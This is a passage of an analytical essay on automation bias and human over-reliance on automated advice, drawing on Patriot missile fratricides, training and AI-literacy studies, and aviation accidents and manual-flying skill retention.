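In the Iraq case, the check is worth much of the crew's minute. If the second source disagrees, the track is almost certainly an aircraft. If it agrees, the odds that the track is a missile are roughly even, and the crew has to consider what a missile would hit. Even a 10% chance of a missile could justify firing if a city lay below and there was no time to check.

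In the saturation attack, a crew that held fire whenever the second source disagreed would be wrong roughly eleven times in twelve. Checking would also take time the crew needed for the next missile. Calibrated doubt therefore means treating the same symbol from the same software differently depending on the situation.

The example leaves out three complications. Several batteries may track one aircraft, so there may be more chances to make a mistake than there are sorties. Errors also cluster in particular situations, so a label might be far less reliable than the 10% figure implies for an aircraft returning to base and far more reliable elsewhere. Finally, the second source only helps if it does not share the software's mistake, a condition that the missing identification reply from the Tornado did not meet.

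Exercises can give crews the wrong idea of how often a missile label is right. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, observed two Patriot battalions preparing for deployment. The crews fought three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, in exercises designed around the worst case. This is sensible preparation for a saturation attack, but crews that practised little else would learn that a missile label is nearly always right. They might then spend months watching friendly aircraft, when a missile label is more likely to be wrong.

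### What the Army changed and what it left alone

After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change it made. The Army added oversight of engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. A new software setting, Weapon Safe, requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calls this a better solution than putting launchers on standby. His team was mildly surprised to find that such design changes increased the need for training, because crews had to learn new ways of working.

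The written rules also changed. According to Brookings, a later Army manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, they could use either mode and typically used automatic. If the software labels an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, as it did the Tornado, the rule for missiles applies, and the aircraft's safety still depends on someone doubting the label.

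Training itself improved less. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, researchers watched a unit prepare to test new software meant to correct many of the problems of 2003. Hawley and Mares (2007) report in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that the unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives.

Hawley's team then worked with the Army's Air Defense School to demonstrate deliberate practice. They combined training equipment, new lessons and expert instructors, and tried the training on soldiers from an operational unit. Armed Forces Journal reports a positive outcome but gives no figures. Units could later acquire the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. The same article quotes the Pentagon's director of operational testing,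 who said after a Patriot test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had still not made training substantially longer, and most of its changes were additions to old courses. It still reassigned operators before they became fully proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when crews faced unscripted situations they had not trained for.

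Hawley had recommended many of the reforms that the Army did not adopt, so he is not a neutral source. But Graves and colleagues, who worked for a different Army institute and a contractor, reached a similar view. They interviewed 55 trainers and leaders and found that most training was about procedures. In the exercises they watched, situations that required a real decision, beyond putting tasks in order, came up about once or twice a day. When a crew did badly, instructors reran the same scenario or a close variation, and the crew tended to repeat the procedure instead of working out a new solution.

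Some of their evidence suggests otherwise. Evaluators introduced unfamiliar situations, sometimes at short notice. Of 20 soldiers who later tried out a new training program, 15 said they had already practised critical thinking and problem-solving. But Graves and colleagues had not watched the soldiers' unit train, so they could not tell how much judgment its exercises required.

### What people learn from staged failures

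Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of experiencing an automation failure from the effect of hearing about one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant, with several tasks to do at once and an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, the aid missed faults for some participants, while others were only warned that it might fail.

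The people who had experienced misses were less complacent about the alarms. They did more of their own monitoring and made fewer errors of omission. This fits the prescribing experiment, where a warning was not enough.

Bahner and colleagues found no effect of this experience on how carefully participants checked the aid's diagnoses, or on errors of commission. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, it suggests that people learn about the particular kind of failure they have experienced. A Patriot crew that has practised with missiles the software did not mark may watch the sky more closely and still believe a false missile label. To teach the crew to doubt false labels, an instructor has to include them in the practice.

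The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more pessimistically, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that it affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. Training did reduce one kind of error in Bahner and colleagues' study, which is hard to reconcile with the review's conclusion unless "prevented" means eliminated. Training may make a crew less likely to follow the software when it is wrong, but an organisation should not plan on a trained crew catching every mistake.

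The review also finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Trainees therefore need to practise tough cases with their other tasks running. A trainee who carefully checks one suspicious track in a quiet classroom may stop doing so in combat, when the crew is also watching other tracks, answering the radio and keeping count of its missiles.

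More checking does not guarantee fewer wrong actions, so an evaluation should record both how often trainees open a second screen and what they do afterwards. It should also test whether they do better with failures that the training never included. Bahner and colleagues found only a narrow effect, which is reason to doubt that they will. If practice with missed alarms did not make people more careful about the same aid's diagnoses, it may not prepare them for a new kind of failure in a different system. Patriot crews' trouble with unscripted events in tests adds to this doubt, although those crews had mostly trained by older methods.

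### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

The Army tried to teach judgment directly with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a desktop program that Graves and colleagues developed for new tactical control officers and their assistants. Trainees see a series of radar pictures and information about the mission, the enemy and the state of their own equipment. They decide what to do and select the factors that influenced each decision. The program does not imitate the real system's controls.

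The developers interviewed 26 people with Patriot expertise to find situations that require a decision instead of a procedure. These include dealing with a track that the software has misclassified and choosing whether to repair a fault or keep fighting with a damaged system. The early modules give trainees feedback after each decision, but the later ones withhold it and let a poor choice lead to worse problems, so that trainees have to notice for themselves that something has gone wrong.

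Twenty soldiers tested the program in a single session of up to three hours. Their average scores fell from 76% in the easiest module to between 42% and 53% in the three hardest. Because the problems became harder during the session, these scores cannot show whether anyone was learning. The evidence of benefit comes from the soldiers' own ratings of their skills before and after the training, which rose by a statistically significant amount in six of 11 areas, including setting priorities and anticipating what a hostile aircraft would do.

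Dealing with wrongly classified tracks, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, was not among the six. Soldiers' average rating of their own ability in it rose from 3.7 to 4.3 on a scale that ran up to 7, just short of the researchers' threshold for significance. The study also had no comparison group, and people who have just spent hours on a course may feel more capable whether or not they are. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the program improved anyone's decisions in real operations.

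The validation also included no later test of the soldiers, so it gives no evidence that the benefits last for months. Operators may go a long time without seeing a false label, and their skills could decay in the meantime. A crew trained only once could therefore remain certified with little ability left to catch an error.

Right answers were also hard to define. The program scored trainees by how closely they matched a group of experts, who often disagreed with each other. Some soldiers argued with the answers, and two became visibly frustrated. One said his answers differed because his battery had different procedures. Such arguments can be useful if an instructor leads them, but learning to agree with experts is not the same as learning when the software is wrong. Misclassified tracks are better for this because the scenario's writer knows whether a track is an airliner, and the trainee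 can therefore find out for certain whether doubting the software was justified.

### Teaching doubt without teaching distrust

If staged failures occur in every exercise, trainees may expect the software to fail in combat too, and hold fire against real missiles. Hawley and Mares describe operators as having little room between blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey give some grounds for this concern in *Misuse of automation*. They varied how long people used an automated aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second failure, and found that bad experiences had particularly strong effects.

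Failures also have to be more common in training than in real operations. At the error rate in the example above, an instructor who kept to the true frequency would need to show about 500 friendly aircraft to produce one false label, which no course has time for. But if half the missile labels in an exercise are false, trainees may expect the same proportion in a saturation attack, where that would be disastrously wrong. Instructors can tell them how often such errors occur, although the evidence on warnings suggests that people learn more from experience than from being told.

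The laboratory evidence is somewhat reassuring. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, participants who experienced missed alarms did not become suspicious of everything the aid did, since they checked its diagnoses no more than the other participants did. The narrow effect of staged failures limits their benefit, but it may also limit their harm. However, the study used a simulated plant, and its participants did not have to decide within a minute whether to shoot.

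Training that draws only on real incidents also risks teaching crews to hold fire, because that would have been the right decision in both of the 2003 shootdowns. Graves and colleagues point out that recent US combat offered no example of the opposite mistake, in which a crew lets a hostile aircraft or missile through. They consider that mistake potentially much worse, since a single missile with a chemical or nuclear warhead could kill far more people than a mistaken shot at an aircraft.

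They can correct for this by writing the missing cases themselves. Some scenarios should contain a strange-looking track that really is a missile, or a second source that wrongly contradicts the software. Others should put the same symbol in a quiet sky and then in a mass attack, so that trainees have to change their answer when the odds change. The scoring has to count missiles that crews wrongly let through as well as aircraft they wrongly shot down, because a crew that never fired would get full marks on a test made up only of mislabelled aircraft.

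## Does education about AI reduce over-reliance?

Staged failures seem to teach people mainly about the kinds of failure they have seen. An operator who understands how an AI system works might also know when to doubt it in situations that instructors did not anticipate. Educators call this understanding AI literacy. It usually covers how AI systems produce their answers, what they do well and where they go wrong.

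*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) sets out the case for teaching people about AI. Many users don't know, for instance, that a language model's explanation of an answer may not match how it reached that answer. Teaching could correct that, but people who understand a system's flaws may still accept its wrong answers.

### A little knowledge may be worse than none

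*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, preprint 2023, journal article 2024) examined how reliance varies with what people already know about AI. The researchers surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

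They also scored each person's AI background. The score combined familiarity (such as having read about AI in the news), experience (such as coding or using AI applications) and knowledge, which they tested with two quiz questions. The table gives the study's estimates of how often people changed their answers after AI advice.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
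| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn link this rise and fall to the "beginner's bubble", in which people who have learned a little about a subject become overconfident. They interpret the pattern to mean that people who know nothing about AI avoid it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

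Their main measure doesn't quite support that, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. On the combined score, people with the strongest background changed their answers less often (16%) than complete beginners (20%). If the beginners' rate is a sign of aversion, it is unclear why the experts' lower rate should be a sign of good judgment. Horowitz and Kahn do have some evidence about accuracy. When the algorithm suggested correcting a wrong first answer, people who had done badly in the practice rounds were right about 50% of the time if they had little AI background, and nearly 70% if they had a lot.

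Only 25 of the 9,000 people got both quiz questions right, so the top of the curve is based on very few people. The study also compared people who already differed and didn't teach any of them, so it can't show that a person would move along the curve while learning. If people do, a short course could make beginners rely on AI more.

### Cadets at West Point

Three years after that survey, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to people who knew more about AI. They invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

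Kahn and colleagues looked for over-reliance only in the easier rounds, where people could find the right answer themselves by checking the picture against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
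| Rejected correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The estimates adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI are about twice the raw ones. This is apparently because the raw figures are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, whereas the adjusted figures cover only the rounds in which the advice was wrong. If the advice was wrong in about half of the easy rounds, the raw rates become 7.8% for the cadets (20 of 258) and 18.0% for the public (143 of 796), so the adjustment itself hardly changed the gap.

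The cadets' advantage may be larger than it looks. Wrong advice could lead people to abandon a right answer only if they had one to begin with, and the cadets probably started with more right answers.

Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that West Point reduces automation bias without reducing algorithm aversion. But the figures are hard to accept as stated, because if about half the advice was correct, rejecting correct advice in 44% of all rounds would mean that the cadets turned it down nearly nine times in ten.

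More probably, the figure includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, so the cadet had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only advice that contradicted the first answer, but 516 is about the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. The near-equal rates are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse to AI.

### Whether teaching explains the gap

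Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI made the West Point cadets better judges of the advice, though they accept that their experiment cannot prove this. West Point teaches every cadet some AI and decision-making, and the cadets scored about twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The young people in the public sample responded almost the same way to both descriptions.

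Paying attention to testing is a good habit that education might teach. It could not have helped much in this task, because the researchers had randomised which recommendations were right, and a "tested" adviser was no more accurate than an untested one.

If knowing about AI protected the cadets, people with more AI background should have made fewer errors. The regression did not show this, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for AI background. The background score is crude, and its knowledge component rests on two quiz questions, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the evidence that cadets knew more about AI comes from the same measure.

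The cadets also changed their answers about equally often in response to the algorithm and the human analyst, and less often than the public in both cases. A lesson about AI's weaknesses would more likely have made them doubt the algorithm in particular. Their general reluctance to change an answer looks more like confidence in their own judgment, which could have come from decision-making training, selection for the academy or skill at the task.

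They had reason to be confident, since they got 77% right in the practice rounds. The public's 52% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, even from an untested adviser, so some of what the study counts as automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing. However, practice scores did not predict errors in the regression either, which counts against this explanation, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

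West Point selects its cadets rather than being assigned them at random, and they expect to use such systems in combat one day, so they may have tried harder. The cadets also all came from one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries.

The surveys were also three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and public experience of AI grew considerably in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person is still a beginner with AI. Their reply is more convincing about people's ability to do the task than about their attitudes to AI, since people who have used chatbots for two years may treat an algorithm's advice differently.

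Horowitz and Kahn used the general public in the earlier study partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently. The West Point results are a good reason to drop that assumption, whatever caused the difference.

The experiment also covers only part of what an operator does. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the study could not measure errors of omission. The survey took about 12 minutes, and the only pressure on participants was a time limit of a few seconds, which does not resemble the stress of combat.

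### What officers say about AI

Surveys of attitudes give a reassuring picture of the US military. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow on cadets' views of future war, and a survey experiment by Lushenko on trust in AI within the US military. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, respondents in some military samples trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of how people should use and oversee it.

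The West Point cadets gave similarly mixed answers. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and less likely to call it sinister, but more worried that it was dangerous. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

An officer who endorses careful oversight in a questionnaire may still approve a recommendation without checking it. People's attitudes to AI do not always match how much they rely on it, as Lee and See's distinction between the two implies. The cadets' overall trust score was slightly higher than the public's, even though they followed wrong advice less often, and trust did not predict errors in the regression.

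### Experiments that taught people about AI

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly chose some of the high-school seniors in their study to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

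The students followed the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. Puppart and Aru also found that students who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations. The text apparently made them more suspicious without helping them tell which recommendations were wrong.

Telling people to be suspicious of AI may work no better. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI system that became less accurate during the session. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

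The harm from such side effects depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that people are choosing between two answers and a lesson makes them 10 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice and 5 points less likely to follow right advice. If half the advice is wrong, as it was in the puzzle experiment, the lesson prevents five errors in every 100 decisions and causes 2.5. If only 5% of the advice is wrong, it prevents half an error and causes nearly five. A lesson that looks useful in the laboratory could therefore make decisions worse with a system that is usually right.

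Hands-on teaching has produced better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. They then practised predicting whether a question would get a useful answer, judging the answer and trying again. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended worked through six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

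The pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they followed it up 59.2% of the time, versus 27.9% for the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, but their final scores were only a little higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

Pupils who attended the workshop were not significantly better at telling complete questions from incomplete ones. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop may have made pupils more likely to act when they noticed a problem, without making them much better at noticing. In terms of the operator's five steps, it helped more with checking than with doubting. Here too, doubt alone could do harm. Pupils who had not attended tended to do worse when they replaced a complete question with their own, probably because they didn't know which details to keep.

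The workshop combined explanation with practice, so this experiment doesn't show that explaining AI works alone. Clerc and colleagues also had to assign whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Reading a text and attending a workshop may well have different effects, but the two studies also differed in the pupils' ages, the task and what the researchers measured.

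### Physicians with 20 hours of training

One might expect longer courses for professionals to do more. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy programme. The team released the results as a preprint in 2025. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a paper on medical language models, lists the trial as published in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

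According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. Those who received the faulty suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

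Twenty hours of teaching evidently did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. But every participant had received the teaching, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done just as badly or much worse.

The difference in scores also does not measure over-reliance directly. The group given good advice would probably have scored higher even if nobody in the group given bad advice had believed a wrong suggestion. A third group working without ChatGPT would have helped to separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice.

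Two related trials also lacked an untrained group for comparison, because all their participants had AI training. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way of prompting 72 physicians to scrutinise the advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* looked at the effect of having a language model to consult in a trial of 60 physicians.

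### Knowing about AI and feeling knowledgeable

Many studies measure AI literacy by asking people how much they know. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no correlation between students' self-reported literacy and their reliance on AI, possibly because students can feel knowledgeable without being able to spot an unreliable answer. Clerc and colleagues similarly found that pupils' questionnaire answers about AI were unrelated to how well they did with it.

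Feeling knowledgeable could even be a hazard. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. This seems to conflict with Horowitz and Kahn's curve, on which overconfidence should fade as people learn more. However, the ChatGPT study measured how well people thought they had done, while Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people changed an answer.

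Education may also change how people rely on AI without changing how much they rely on it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that literacy predicted whether students used AI critically, but not how heavily they used it. A study that only counts how often people accept advice would miss this change, and a questionnaire used to certify operators could fail to show that it hasn't happened.

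### A trial that would isolate the effect of education

A convincing trial would randomly assign people with similar experience from one organisation to four groups. One would learn how the system works, another would practise with its failures, a third would do both, and the fourth would spend the same number of hours on an unrelated subject. Comparing the groups would show what learning how the system works adds by itself and whether it makes practice more effective. A fifth group could spend the time learning to recognise aircraft, since the cadets' advantage may have come from being better at the task itself.

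Everyone would then do the same task, giving a first answer before seeing any advice. The researchers could count how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice, and how often they refused advice that would have corrected a wrong answer. They would also need some threats that the system never flagged, to catch errors of omission, and some cases without advice, to show how well people do on their own. The advice should be wrong about as often as it is in service, or at least the scoring should allow for the difference.

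The scoring counts refusals of good advice, which matters because people sometimes do best by leaving the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. A course that made pilots more sceptical of automation in general could be dangerous during these launches.

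Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose untrained people follow wrong advice 18% of the time, as the public did in the West Point comparison, and a course reduces this to 12%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, researchers would need about 550 decisions with wrong advice in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would need more if each person made several decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. If wrong advice were as rare in the test as it is in service, most decisions would provide no evidence about over-reliance, and researchers would need far more decisions in total.

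Kahn argues that armed forces have unusual control over the people who use their systems, through training, doctrine and testing. That should make this kind of trial easier for them to run, since they already decide who takes which course and can call the same soldiers back. They could retest the soldiers after six months, on both the old software and a new version. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after only two days, on chatbots that newer models have since surpassed.

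## Keeping the skill to take over: lessons from aviation and medicine

A retest after six months would also show how much skill the soldiers had lost. Losing it weakens their control, because an operator who wants to overrule a machine needs a reason to think it is wrong and, usually, a better alternative. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot has to fly the aircraft, and a doctor who thinks software has missed a growth has to find it. Operators who can't do the task may be right to leave the machine alone, since they would probably do worse.

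Airlines have long dealt with this problem, because their pilots supervise automation for most of a flight and may have to take over without warning.

### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, the speed readings then disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a fallback with less protection against a stall. The pilots then destabilised the aircraft with their own control inputs. They did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and they were late to notice how far they had strayed from their flight path.

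An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012), the co-pilots of Air France Flight 447 were startled and never understood that they were in a stall. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that the aircraft left its safe flying limits less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, before the captain could return from his rest break. It fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes (AeroSafety World, 2012), killing all 228 people aboard.

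On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too high, with the runway clearly visible. The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain who was learning to fly the 777 under an instructor. He selected an autopilot mode that, as AIN's *Asiana 214* explains, commanded the aircraft to climb to a previously set height of 3,000 feet. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the thrust levers, which put the autothrottle into a mode where it no longer adjusted engine power to hold the chosen speed. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that both pilots expected the autothrottle to maintain their airspeed and turned their attention elsewhere. The aircraft got too low and slow and struck a seawall. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*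 (2014).

The two crews had trouble with different parts of the job.

| | Air France 447 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand | The pilots' inputs destabilised the aircraft, and they had no training in hand-flying it at high altitude | The pilot mismanaged the descent and did not trim the aircraft (rebalance its controls) below 170 knots |
| Understanding the automation | The autopilot had disconnected, leaving the controls in an unusual mode | The pilot had switched off automatic speed control without meaning to |
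| Recognising the situation | The pilots did not realise that the aircraft was stalling | The pilots did not monitor their airspeed properly and were slow to abandon the landing |

Each weakness needs a different kind of practice. The NTSB concluded that the Asiana pilot was experienced but "lacked critical flying skills", and that more manual flying would help pilots cope when they have to manoeuvre. However, smooth hand-flying would not have taught him when the autothrottle stops controlling speed. The NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had both described these systems inadequately. Asiana crews also had an informal routine of switching off both flight directors (the displays that show a pilot how to steer) at the same time. AIN reports that this would have restored automatic speed control, but this crew never had both off at once.

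Hand-flying in good weather would not have taught the Air France pilots to recognise a stall at high altitude with false speed readings. Their main error was failing to recognise the stall, while the Asiana pilots misunderstood the automation and monitored the flight poorly.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested these abilities separately. They built on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. Casner and colleagues asked whether years of supervising automation had a similar effect on pilots who never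 stopped flying.

Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, took part in sessions of about five hours in a NASA simulator. A co-pilot working with the researchers did the routine tasks they requested but gave no advice, so nobody would alert a pilot who had missed something.

The pilots had retained their aircraft-handling skills better than their other skills. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director, and by hand with neither. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from 8% of their assigned speeds with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% with no aids, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids off, so the skills had lasted with very little practice. The skills were less reliable under pressure. When the pilots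 had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 38% of assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 6% in the other.

They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out each next step. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons early in their careers, but none still practised it. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, but four did not set the course for the final approach, three descended below the published minimum height and six did not fly the right heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. The pilots mostly remembered how to operate the equipment, but made mistakes when they had to work out where they were and what to do next.

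The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and then introduced three.

| | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Looked at other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned height or heading, or set off the stall warning | 75% | 38% | 94% |

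Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but many did not check it. Twelve of the 16 strayed from their assigned height, including all five who did not look at the other altimeters. Seven of the 11 who did look also strayed, although some of those seven may have looked too late.

The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447. A single blockage made every airspeed reading wrong in the same way, so pilots could not find the true speed by comparing the readings. All but one pilot followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Most then correctly lowered the nose, but half of them went on to trigger the warning between four and 13 times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because their airlines used only a few familiar faults in training.

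Casner and colleagues think that pilots' mental skills depend on whether they follow along while the automation flies. The researchers asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and about 7% when flying by hand with no aids. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

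This correlation among 16 pilots is suggestive at most. People who concentrate well may monitor automation closely and also cope better with faults, without one causing the other. Casner and colleagues also did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so they inferred the loss of skill from the pilots' errors. They stress that the encouraging result for handling came from pilots who had first learned to fly by hand thoroughly. Pilots who learn mainly with automation might have less skill to retain.

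### When pilots may switch the autopilot off

Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until they were down to 1,000 feet. On a normal approach, that leaves less than a minute and a half of hand-flying. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. If all their flights lasted ten hours and two pilots took turns to land, each would make about 31 landings a year. Under a policy like Asiana's, each pilot would then fly approaches by hand for roughly 45 minutes a year, and less if the aircraft carried relief pilots.

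Such policies may also affect pilots' confidence. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation quotes Kathy Abbott of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who said that pilots sometimes "abdicated too much responsibility" to automation. She attributed this partly to airline policies that favoured automation and so conveyed a lack of trust in pilots.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) now advises airlines to permit and encourage manual flying on ordinary passenger flights. It recommends that pilots at least periodically fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and potentially the entire flight. It also recommends practising with different combinations of aids, such as with the autopilot off but the autothrottle on, or everything off. This gives pilots some experience of how the systems behave together, which the Asiana pilot lacked on the 777.

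The captain decides when to fly by hand, after considering the weather, the traffic, the condition of the aircraft and the crew's experience and fatigue. Some airspace procedures require the autopilot because they need precise flying. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as a ban on flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Casner and colleagues' study cannot be used to set a quota, because it did not compare different amounts of practice.

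Letting the captain decide when to fly by hand makes sense for safety, since a tired crew in heavy traffic should not be practising. But it also means crews can comply with the policy without practising, because a captain who expects criticism for an untidy hand-flown approach can always find a reason to leave the autopilot on. Relief pilots on long flights may not get the chance at all, so the FAA wants airlines to give them regular time at the controls.

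This guidance is advisory. An airline can satisfy the regulations in another way, and the FAA says plainly that the document does not have the force of law. The FAA lists it as active. The training regulations behind it are binding on US airlines. They require pilots to practise several things by hand:

- slow flight, and flight without reliable airspeed readings;
- instrument departures and arrivals;
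- recovery from a bounced landing;
- preventing and recovering from stalls;
- recovery from an upset, in which the aircraft ends up in an attitude or at a speed far outside normal flight.

The training aid that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, draws on defines an aircraft as being in an upset if its nose is more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, or if it banks more than 45 degrees. An aircraft within those limits is also in an upset if its speed is wrong for the conditions.

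Several of these exercises address what went wrong on Air France 447. But an airline can meet the requirement with an exercise that pilots know in advance. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's real skill. It suggests unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, autothrottle or guidance from air traffic control.

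### Practising emergencies that come as a surprise

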